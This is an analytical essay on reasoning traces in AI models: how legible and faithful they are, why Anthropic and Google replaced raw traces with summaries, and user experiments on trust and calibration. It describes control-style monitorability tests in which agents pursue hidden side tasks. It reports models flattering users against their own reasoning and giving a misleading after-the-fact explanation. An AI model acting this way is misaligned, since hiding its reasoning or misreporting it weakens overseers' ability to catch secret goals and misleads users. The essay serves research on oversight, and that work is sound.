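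### How legible open-weight traces are

Early measurements made R1 look much less readable than it probably is. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsense phrases and random words before giving a coherent reply. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with a different hosting company, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. R1 again answered 100 hard science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from about 20% to zero. R1 also got more answers right, so the first host had probably been running a damaged version of the model. Jose agreed that the hosting had contaminated the original results. Another forum post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, describes difficulty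 reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and warns about relying on a language model to detect it.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models. Instead of asking a judge to rate them, they gave progressively longer portions of each trace to much weaker models and measured how often those models then answered correctly. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from China's Moonshot AI, came first and R1 third. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved the problems most accurately but came eleventh on this measure. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39).

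No model ranked in the top three on all five of the study's measures, which also included brevity and repetition. R1 ranked eleventh for brevity. The long, repetitive traces that tired Bhambri's readers gave a small model more material it could use, so "legible" can mean different things depending on the reader. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models because their developers provide only summaries of the traces.

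A trace can get a perfect legibility score without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates legibility from 0 to 4, and a trace can count as legible even if it is "uninformative of the model's final output". Part of the score depends on whether the trace stays in the language of the prompt, which is what DeepSeek rewarded. After all of this training, R1's traces still left out most of the hints it used in Anthropic's test. DeepSeek had rewritten traces, filtered them and rewarded them for staying in one language, but it never checked them against what had led the model to its answer.

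## Claude and Gemini: raw reasoning replaced by summaries

In February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let users read its raw trace. Google did the same that spring for Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, a website where developers try out prompts. Within one week in May, both companies began replacing raw traces with summaries.

### What Anthropic expected from a visible trace

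Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) listed trust, alignment and interest as the benefits of showing the trace. Users who could watch Claude reason would find its answers easier to understand and check. Safety researchers had already used contradictions between a model's trace and its reply to look for deception. People also liked watching Claude reason, including staff with backgrounds in maths and physics, who found the trace eerily similar to how they worked through problems themselves.

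Anthropic also described several drawbacks, including that users might find the trace colder than Claude's replies because it hadn't received the usual character training. Anthropic wanted Claude to be free to try wrong and half-baked ideas before answering. DeepSeek had made the opposite choice with R1 and rewritten training examples in a conversational first person.

Faithfulness was another problem. Anthropic's results at that point suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of the trace, so the company could not base strong safety arguments on reading it. Attackers might also study the trace to find better jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

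Anthropic called its last concern "much more speculative". If models learned during training that their thoughts would be displayed, they might start to think in less predictable ways or hide some thoughts. Displaying a trace does not itself change the model, so the risk is again that complaints about traces lead to training against them.

Anthropic therefore called the display a research preview. When part of a trace discussed topics such as weapons or cyberattacks, the company encrypted that part and showed a notice in its place. A footnote suggested a compromise for later models, training Claude to be truthful when asked about its thoughts but not to reveal them by default.

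### Claude 4: a second model for long traces

The preview lasted three months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* announced that a smaller model would condense long traces. The company said this was necessary only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed raw traces for advanced prompt writing could ask the sales team about a "Developer Mode".

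The change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to a statement in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). A draft of the announcement also mentioned protecting competitive advantages, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps*.

The 5% of traces long enough to be summarized matter more than their share suggests, because they presumably come from the hardest problems. Those are the traces a developer most needs for debugging and a rival would most like to train on. Summaries can also fix the cold tone and make an attacker's work harder, but they can't make the underlying trace more faithful.

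### The Gemini protest

Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio at its I/O conference. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called this "a fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation. The post received 107 likes. In its first reply, Google confirmed the change and asked developers how they had been using the raw thoughts.

Many of these developers had used the trace to catch misread instructions. Gemini broke down the request near the start of its trace, so a developer could spot a misunderstanding within a paragraph, correct the prompt and run it again. One customer, who had relied on the trace to check whether Gemini was following a detailed set of custom instructions, had cancelled their subscription and urged others to do the same.

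Developers also used traces to manage long conversations. A model working on code may generate thousands of tokens on failed attempts, and that text can distract it later. One developer read the trace to decide which parts were still useful and which to delete before continuing. Another read traces as they streamed in to understand their own codebase better, and wrote that this made them feel like an engineer again instead of an "LLM slot machine addict".

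Some users valued the trace because it was blunter than the reply. One found that Gemini's replies praised their work without mentioning its problems, which appeared in the trace. Another looked for passages in which the model noted that the user was clearly wrong, decided it was better to stay positive, and praised them anyway. A user who saw only the reply would not learn about the mistake. This pattern would be expected if training had rewarded pleasant replies and put less pressure on the trace, though the thread has no information about how Google trained Gemini.

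While the engineers wanted the raw trace back for debugging, another user wanted it just as much because it had made Gemini feel like "a genuine conversation partner". A friendly trace with no diagnostic value might have satisfied that user equally well, so a company that counts such requests can't treat them all as demand for accurate information.

These accounts come from annoyed customers who chose to post, and nobody measured whether raw traces helped them fix prompts faster. Still, the uses they describe are specific, and several don't require a completely faithful trace. If a trace misstates the request, the developer learns something useful even if the trace omits other influences on the answer.

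### Google's reply

Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identifies as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the longer answer. In a post in *Massive Regression* (2025), he accepted that raw thoughts had "clear" value and that some uses required them. He pointed out that Google had disabled raw thoughts in the API months earlier, so the summaries were a gain for programs that called Gemini. AI Studio had kept the raw text until the summaries replaced it because developers found it useful.

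Some users suspected that summaries had made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic", since the model still reasoned with its full thoughts. His reply addressed the quality of the answers, but developers had still lost a debugging tool.

He defended the summaries in the consumer app as a real improvement, because very few people there read the thoughts. He said restoring the raw thoughts in AI Studio was "something we can explore", and expected that they might become a critical requirement as models took on more complex work. Sixteen months later, Google still documented summaries as the only reasoning text the API returns, and advised developers to analyse them when a response was not what they expected.

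Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who also worked on the comparison of readable and useful traces in the R1 section, doubted that customers had lost much. He told VentureBeat that most users couldn't make sense of raw traces, and that R1 could produce 30 pages for a simple planning problem. He thought summaries would be easier to understand but might not reflect what the model had done. He compared them to a teacher's presentation of a solved problem, which follows whatever order is easiest for the class and omits the kind of false starts that the developers on Google's forum were mostly asking to see.

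### How a summary reaches the customer

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current guide for developers, describes the process for Claude:

1. The main model writes its raw trace on the server.
2. A different model turns the trace into a summary, which can reach the customer while the main model is still working.
3. The main model writes its answer without ever receiving the summary.
4. The API returns the answer, the summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace. When the developer sends the encrypted copy back with a later message, the server decrypts it so that Claude can pick up its earlier reasoning.

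The summary is therefore a side branch. Anthropic could replace every summary with a line of poetry and Claude's answer would be the same.

Customers nevertheless pay for the whole trace. At Claude Opus 4's launch price of $75 per million output tokens, a 10,000-token trace cost 75 cents whether the summary ran to 2,000 tokens or 200. Willison called this "a frustrating note" when he read the documentation in May 2025. Google likewise charges for the full thoughts and reports how many tokens they contained. One developer in the Gemini thread objected that customers, who see only the summary, can no longer check that number against the text, though nobody there showed that Google had miscounted.

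### What a summary can lose

In the invoice example, the items add up to $110 but the printed total is $120. The raw trace might read: "That adds up to 110. The bottom line says 120. Maybe there's a delivery charge I can't see. Go with 120." A second model might summarise this as "I added the items and compared the result with the printed total." The summary is true, but it omits the one fact that mattered to the customer, that the numbers disagreed. The customer now has more reason to trust a wrong answer than if they had seen no reasoning.

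A summary has to leave something out, and doubts or abandoned attempts look like clutter once the model has settled on an answer. A summariser can therefore drop them without anyone intending it, even though they would give readers reason to be careful.

The notation from the earlier definition of faithfulness makes the limit precise. Call the trace C and the summary S. If the second model works only from the trace, then for any fact X that a reader might want to know, such as whether the model copied the printed total:

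I(X;S) ≤ I(X;C)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one variable from another. This result, the data processing inequality, means that summarising cannot add information about X that the trace lacked. If the trace contains invented working, even a perfect summary will repeat it. A person with two minutes may still learn more from the summary, because they could not read the whole trace in that time.

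### Do summaries match the traces?

Anthropic tells developers that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" but gives no measure of how well. There is little outside evidence. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the hidden traces they recovered were more detailed than the displayed summaries. But any summary omits detail, so this difference alone does not make the summaries misleading.

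METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gives indirect evidence. The researchers gave AI agents a main task and a secret side task, such as copying a phrase into a file, and asked other models to monitor them. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed its side task, the monitors caught it 52% of the time without its reasoning and 80% of the time with the raw trace. (The introduction to the work reports a gain of over 50 points, which does not match these figures.)

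The trace helped partly because some side tasks left almost no other evidence. For example, an agent that has to count the odd numbers in a short list can do all the counting in its reasoning, so its only visible action is writing one digit to a file.

Access to reasoning made much less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR worked from summarised traces for that model, which may have left out the incriminating parts. But the monitors already caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning, so there was little room for improvement. And if Sonnet 4.5 resembled the first Claude 4 models, for which Anthropic said only 5% of traces needed condensing, much of the text may not have been summarised at all.

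A better test would give the same monitor the same runs twice, once with the raw trace and once with the summary. A company could run a similar test for customers by asking developers to find the cause of a wrong answer from each version. Anthropic and Google have both versions for every request, so they could run these tests far more easily than an outsider.

### Who decides what a good summary is

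Like OpenAI, Anthropic can now respond to complaints about its displayed reasoning without changing the raw trace. If customers find the text cold, the company can revise the summariser's prompt, which is "subject to change" according to Amazon's copy of Anthropic's documentation. Customers see a summary written for readers, and the raw trace stays useful for monitoring.

Kilpatrick told developers that Google had labelled its API summaries experimental to collect feedback on them. In May 2025 that feedback could cover accuracy, because the people complaining had been reading raw Gemini traces days earlier. One of them said that the new summaries boiled down to "I am thinking…". Someone who started using Gemini in 2026 can't make that comparison, and can only report that a summary was clear, dull or too long. If Google improves its summaries based on those reports, they will become easier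 to read, but will become more faithful to the raw reasoning only by chance.

Developers exert some pressure for accurate summaries. When a summary misidentifies the part of a prompt that caused a problem, a developer who changes that part sees no improvement and may eventually stop trusting the summaries. This signal is slow and noisy because prompts fail for many reasons. An ordinary user asking for medical or legal information may never discover that a summary was misleading. Neither company has published evidence that it tunes summaries for approval. A company that wanted accurate summaries could score them against its own raw traces.

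### Claude Code hides the summary too

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped showing reasoning by default in Claude Code, its coding agent. That spring, users of the forum Hacker News discussed an analysis which claimed that Claude's depth of thinking had dropped by about 67%. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that the company had hidden the thinking "since most people don't look at it". Hiding it also reduced delays, because Claude Code no longer had to wait for summaries. Users could turn the summaries back on in a settings file.

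Cherny said that the model was still thinking and that only the display had changed. He wrote that the missing text had probably misled the analysis, which relied on stored transcripts. But he also listed two changes that had affected how much Claude thought. Claude Opus 4.6 now set the length of its own reasoning, and Anthropic had lowered its default effort to medium. A customer could not have told from an empty log whether the model was thinking less or its reasoning was just hidden.

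Several users replied that they did look at the reasoning. One stopped Claude when its thinking went in the wrong direction. Another often noticed from the reasoning that they had left something out of the prompt. A third had programs watching for the word "pragmatic", which in their experience meant that Claude was about to take a shortcut. The programs then interrupted Claude and told it to do the correct fix. Another user disagreed, having often seen Claude write confused thoughts and then do the right thing. Much of what these users read was probably already summarised, so summaries can evidently help users steer Claude, even if they are poor records of its reasoning.

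Cherny and Kilpatrick both justified their decisions on the grounds that few people read the reasoning. Readership is a sensible basis for deciding what to display, but a poor measure of the text's value. Few people read server error logs either, and those who do are usually trying to find out what went wrong.

Hidden reasoning can make it harder to find out why a model made a decision in those cases. In a June 2026 discussion, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, a developer described reviewing code in which Claude Opus 4.8 had built a needlessly complicated new module. When asked why, Claude said the team could then deploy the module as a separate service. Another reason emerged only after much more questioning. A recent line in the project's instruction file had led Claude to treat the existing module as old code it was forbidden to extend.

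The developer believed that the thinking process would have exposed this immediately. It might have, but the second explanation was also given after the fact, although an actual line in a file made it more credible. The first explanation was fluent but apparently wrong, and the team had nothing to check it against. Another participant in the discussion had never found full traces very useful and preferred summaries because they took up less space.

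The discussion followed McCanna's post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*. McCanna had opened his local session logs to read Claude's reasoning and found a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. Anthropic holds the key, and getting the full trace required an enterprise agreement. McCanna advised readers to remember this before promising anyone an audit trail. A firm can still record what its agent received, did and replied, but its logs contain no readable record of the reasoning in between.

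### What customers can see in late 2026

Anthropic's API changed in the same way as Claude Code. By April 2026, it returned no thinking text by default for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, and the same default now applies to all the newer models. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer can start to appear sooner. Omitting the text does not reduce what the customer pays.

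| | Claude API, newer models | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by default | No reasoning text | No reasoning text |
| Available on request | Trace summary, or progress updates alone | Trace summary |
| Form in which developers hold the full reasoning | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Basis of the charge | Full raw trace | Full raw trace |

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could show about 95% of raw traces in full, but it now says that no display setting returns them. Asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the reply may not work either, because on several current models the API can refuse such a request under the category "reasoning_extraction". The guide directs developers to the summaries instead. These refusals resemble the first part of the compromise in Anthropic's February 2025 footnote, in which Claude could decline to reveal its thoughts but would be truthful about them when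 asked.

Reasoning summaries are optional in Google's newer Interactions API. According to the Korean edition of Google's guide, *Gemini 생각*, each reasoning step must include an encrypted signature, but the summary may be empty, for instance when the model has done too little reasoning.

Recent Claude models can also write a "progress update" between actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, on what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as written for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning. In its example, Claude reports that a program never refreshes an expired login token, then says it is about to edit the relevant file.

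A note like this helps someone supervising an agent stop it before it edits the wrong file. But the main model writes the note itself, so if a grader rewards updates that users like, the training affects the main model and not just a separate summariser. The raw trace can stay outside that grading if Anthropic keeps the two separate in training. A new setting shows customers only the progress updates, but when a developer requests full summaries, the API returns the updates and the summarised reasoning in the same format, without marking which text began as reasoning and which as a message to the user.

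## A logic-test experiment: traces that please without helping

Developers who complained about losing Gemini's raw traces believed that reading them had helped, but nobody had measured whether it did. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help ordinary users in *Explaining Too Much?*. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems and an AI assistant, and varied how much of the assistant's reasoning each person saw.

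### The problems and the three displays

The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one, participants read Voltaire's line that common sense is not so common and had to choose which of five other statements was most like it. The researchers picked ten problems on which the AI models got only five right, so a participant who copied every AI answer would score about 5. Participants did not know which answers were wrong.

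Each participant saw one of three displays:

- **Answer only** (187 people). OpenAI's GPT-5 gave its answer without any reasoning.
- **Full trace** (183 people). The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b showed its raw trace, and participants then had to click a "Final Answer" button if they wanted to see its answer.
- **Summary with answer** (189 people). GPT-5 showed a summary of its reasoning and then its answer in the same message.

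The researchers used a different model for the full traces because OpenAI does not release GPT-5's. Participants had to send the assistant at least one message per problem and could ask unlimited follow-up questions. After each problem, they rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten problems they had got right, and the researchers promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

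Fernandes and colleagues preregistered their predictions that both kinds of trace would raise scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance.

### Better ratings without better scores

| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate (out of 10) | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
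| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Pleasantness of use (−3 to +3) | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.12 |

Both predictions failed. People who read summaries scored about the same as people who saw only answers. Individual scores varied widely, so the summary's true effect is probably between a loss of 0.4 correct answers and a gain of 0.2. Both groups used GPT-5, but summary readers trusted the assistant more and found it more pleasant to use. People who read full traces also rated the assistant higher than the answer-only group did, but they got fewer problems right.

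Participants' opinions of the reasoning did not reflect this. They rated its usefulness at 79 out of 100 for full traces and 75 for summaries. The summary group also took the longest, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43 for the answer-only group, though it spent some of that time answering extra questions about the reasoning after each problem.

When asked how they had used the assistant, 35% of the full-trace group described taking their answers mainly from it, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the model's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it.

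### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Fernandes and colleagues measured this by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence. Someone who is 80% confident on every problem and gets six out of ten right has a calibration error of 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. A positive value means overconfidence. The average error was +0.19 in the answer-only group, +0.27 in the full-trace group and +0.22 in the summary group.

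An average can hide a lot, since doubts about right answers can cancel out misplaced confidence in wrong ones. The Brier score avoids this by scoring each problem separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

For the person above:

(6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 4 × (0.8 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (0.24 + 2.56) ÷ 10 = 0.28

Lower scores are better, and someone who leaves the slider at 50 for every problem scores 0.25. All three groups did worse than this on average: 0.289 for answer only, 0.342 for full traces and 0.296 for summaries.

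The full-trace group did worst on both measures, and the researchers conclude that exposure to traces inflated people's bias. I don't think the numbers support this. Average confidence was almost the same with full traces (81.1) as with answers alone (80.7), and so were the final estimates. The full-trace group was more overconfident because it got fewer problems right. If something other than the trace lowered its scores, that also explains the extra overconfidence.

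The results on whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones are easier to interpret. In every group, people were only about 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Useful reasoning should have widened this gap by making people doubt their mistakes, but neither the full traces nor the summaries did.

### Why the full-trace group may have scored lower

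The full-trace group used a different model, which might have hurt the group's scores. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b both got five of the ten problems right, but one model's mistakes may have been more convincing than the other's. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which one model may have answered better than the other.

The "Final Answer" button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because it let people form their own view before they saw the model's. That is a reasonable guess about how people used it, but hardly anyone mentioned the button in their comments. The experiment shows that this combination of model, trace and button was associated with lower scores, but not how much the trace contributed.

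Comparing the summary and answer-only groups is much safer because both used GPT-5 and neither had to click for the answer. However, only the people who saw reasoning had to rate it after each of the ten problems, which might have affected how they felt about the assistant. Still, the extra questions are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the summaries.

A better test of full traces would compare one model's traces with summaries of those traces, as the researchers suggest. It could also include people working without AI. All three groups here had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether any of them did better than they would have alone.

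### Did enjoyment make people overestimate themselves?

Fernandes and colleagues also investigated why people who saw reasoning might overrate their own performance. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They tested two possible steps, trust in the assistant and the "hedonic" part of the pleasantness score, which covers how interesting and exciting people found the assistant. The hedonic ratings were 0.73 for answer only, 1.32 for full traces and 1.31 for summaries.

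Seeing either kind of reasoning raised enjoyment ratings by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people with equal trust, each additional standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on overestimation, through enjoyment, of about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of a question. Trust had no clear effect of its own once the analysis accounted for enjoyment.

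The researchers' explanation is that fluent text is pleasant to read, and people mistake the ease of reading it for understanding the problem. This is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly. Participants rated the assistant after finishing the problems, so people who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason. Trust and enjoyment were also closely related (a correlation of 0.65), and trust had an indirect effect when the researchers analysed it alone. The summary group's overestimate was not significantly larger than the answer-only group's, so there was little to explain for summaries.

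### People value work they can see

Another possible explanation for the higher ratings predates reasoning models. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked 266 people to search for flights on a simulated travel site. While they waited, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching. Everyone got identical flights, but people who had seen the list valued the service at 5.36 out of 7, against 4.96 for the others.

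In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slower one, again with identical results. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. Without the display, those figures were 42% and 23%.

Buell and Norton then varied how much work the site appeared to do, with some searches covering 3 sites and others 36. Displaying the work raised people's satisfaction and their intention to use the service again, but the amount of work made no significant difference. Their data were consistent with the explanation that people feel grateful for effort they can see, and so value the service more.

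The effect reversed when the result was visibly bad. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a careful search and then got an unattractive match valued the site less than people who had not seen the search. Participants in the logic experiment had no such disappointment, because they did not find out which of the assistant's answers were wrong.

### Tests with AI

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested a display that looked like a reasoning trace but wasn't one. They had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a bad habit and with a difficult feeling. For some people, a "thinking" panel appeared for five seconds before the advice. GPT-4o wrote the panel's text from a separate prompt, which told it to describe the chatbot's values and intentions in a sentence or two. One version of the panel stressed expertise and another stressed emotional support. The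 prompt for the advice was the same for everyone.

People who saw the expertise text gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from people who saw no panel. The emotional text made the chatbot seem warmer. Neither text significantly increased how competent it seemed or how keen people were to use it again. Participants often took the panel as a sign of effort, and one wrote that the chatbot "was working for me". Another, much like the users of the dating site, was disappointed by basic advice because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

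The group without a panel also did not see the five-second display, so the pause may explain some of the difference. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* that a delay can improve ratings even with no reasoning on screen. They made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's first word. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, and participants often attributed the delay to the AI deliberating.

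Outside the laboratory, watching an answer appear seems to matter more than waiting for it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once instead of gradually. Among the 265 texts that received votes in both forms, a text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect, though the words were identical.

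Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones received no detectable extra votes, and each doubling of the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. Buell and Norton had similarly found that longer waits tended to lower the value people put on the service, even when it displayed its work. But Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters were rewarding visible effort or just found gradual text easier to read. They also studied the display of answers rather than traces.

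Visible effort is therefore a plausible reason for the higher ratings in the logic experiment, but nobody has tested it there. A test could show some participants a display of similar length that contained no reasoning about the problem. If their ratings rose as much as the summary group's, the content of the summaries would be an unlikely cause.

### What a company would learn from its own tests

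Suppose a company compared the answer-only and summary displays with its customers and got the same results as Fernandes and colleagues. The summary would raise trust by 0.22 points and pleasantness by 0.31, but customers would reach the right answer no more often. The company would ship the summary if it measured satisfaction, but if it measured correct answers, it might decide that the summaries weren't worth generating.

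Satisfaction is also much easier to measure than accuracy. A company can ask any customer for a rating, but it can only score accuracy on questions whose answers it knows. Asking customers whether the reasoning was useful would not solve this, since participants rated it highly without scoring any better. Asking how carefully they check their own thinking would not solve it either, because people in the logic experiment who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

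A company could fairly reply that the summaries did not measurably reduce accuracy, and that making a product more pleasant is fine. I find the extra trust harder to defend, because the assistant was wrong on half the problems and the summaries didn't help people notice. The risk is smaller when the assistant is nearly always right, as it may be for many everyday questions. But summaries would raise satisfaction survey scores in both situations.

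Fernandes and colleagues suggest that products ask users for their own tentative answer while the model is still working. They did not test this. People who saw the full trace could form an answer while they waited, but were not asked to write it down. Asking for an answer would make the product more work to use, so a company that judged the feature by user satisfaction might drop it even if it improved people's answers.

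## An experiment with answers the reader cannot check

In the logic experiment, the people who read full traces also used a different model from everyone else. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, avoided this problem by giving every group answers from the same model, DeepSeek's R1, and varying only the text beside them. Participants only had to decide whether R1's answer was right, on problems that were meant to be too hard for them to check.

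### Eight problems and five displays

The problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers chose high-school graduates as participants because they wanted people who had studied the subjects enough to follow an explanation but would need one to judge the answer, since they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

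Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger pool. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- **Answer only.**
- **Raw trace.** R1's full trace and its answer.
- **Summary.** A retelling of the trace by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words.
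- **One-sided explanation.** Up to 250 words from another model, DeepSeek-V3, on why the answer was correct.
- **Two-sided explanation.** Up to 250 words from DeepSeek-V3 on why the answer might be correct, and as many again on why it might be incorrect.

DeepSeek-V3 received the question and R1's answer but not R1's trace. It therefore wrote both kinds of explanation after the fact, for an answer it had not produced.

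### Precision, recall and false trust

Three measures describe how well the participants judged the answers:

Precision = right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Recall = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is therefore 1 minus precision. Someone who flipped a coin to decide whether to accept each answer would score about 50% on all three measures, because half the answers were wrong.

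| Display | Answers accepted | Precision | Recall | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 64.5% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided | 66.0% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided | 57.3% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(Precision and false trust don't always add up to exactly 100%, apparently because the researchers calculated them from slightly different sets of judgements.)

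False trust can fall even if people accept just as many wrong answers, provided they accept more right ones. To find out whether a display made people more gullible, we need the share of wrong answers they accepted. Suppose the raw-trace group judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Recall of 76.0% means they accepted 76 right answers. Precision of 57.9% means those 76 were 57.9% of everything they accepted, which comes to about 131 answers. The other 55 were wrong, so they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. In general, when half the answers are right:

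Share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Palod and colleagues also report this share directly, and the two versions agree closely. The last column below is the reported acceptance of right answers minus that of wrong answers. It would be zero for someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Display | Right answers accepted (reported) | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Gap in points |
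|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 53% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 55% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 52% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

### Did the traces persuade people regardless of correctness?

In Palod and colleagues' pooled figures, showing people the raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with showing only the answer, and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct, but these figures don't support that for traces. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since people who read them also accepted more wrong answers (58.0% against 54.2%), although most of the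 increase was in right answers.

The researchers also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but the answer-only display had the highest false trust of the five. A footnote attributes this to the participants' limited knowledge, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw nothing else. This is probably correct, as that group did little better than chance. But it also suggests that every kind of explanation gave people some basis for judging the answers.

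Compared with showing the answer alone, the two-sided display led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summary did too, by smaller margins, which contradicts a third claim, that only the two-sided display did both.

The experiment was too small to rule out that traces do substantial harm. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the trace's effect on accepting wrong answers between a fall of 14 percentage points and a rise of 14. For right answers, it gives a rise of 2 to 28 points, so the benefit is better supported than the harm.

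The published significance tests don't settle this, because they compare each display only with the two-sided one and never the trace with answer only. People who saw two-sided explanations made correct judgements more often than the answer-only group (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017). The two-sided and raw-trace groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The researchers ran 15 such comparisons, and neither of these two results would remain significant after a strict correction for that many.

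The researchers report only results pooled over all eight problems. Separate results for the four that everyone saw would have given the cleanest comparison, because differences in difficulty could not affect it.

### When people found the reasoning helpful

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from a different question. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of judgements behind them:

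| Display | Judgements where the reasoning helped | Wrong answers accepted in those cases | Right answers accepted in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 56.5% | 43 of 51 (84%) | 55 of 62 (89%) |
| Summary | 64.0% | 44 of 62 (71%) | 55 of 66 (83%) |
| One-sided | 83.0% | 49 of 82 (60%) | 66 of 84 (79%) |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 30 of 66 (45%) | 53 of 73 (73%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, and were almost as likely to accept a wrong one as a right one. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 11 of 49 wrong answers and 20 of 38 right ones. They may have treated being able to follow the trace as a sign that the answer was right. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

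The one-sided explanation received the best ratings for showing how R1 had reached its answer. DeepSeek-V3 generated it without any information about R1's reasoning, so people were rating how well the explanation read. The raw trace, the only display that contained R1's own working, received the worst ratings.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. On problems they thought they could solve with more time, the two-sided group judged 64.0% of answers correctly, the raw-trace group 61.7%, the summary group 51.8% and the answer-only group 47.4%.

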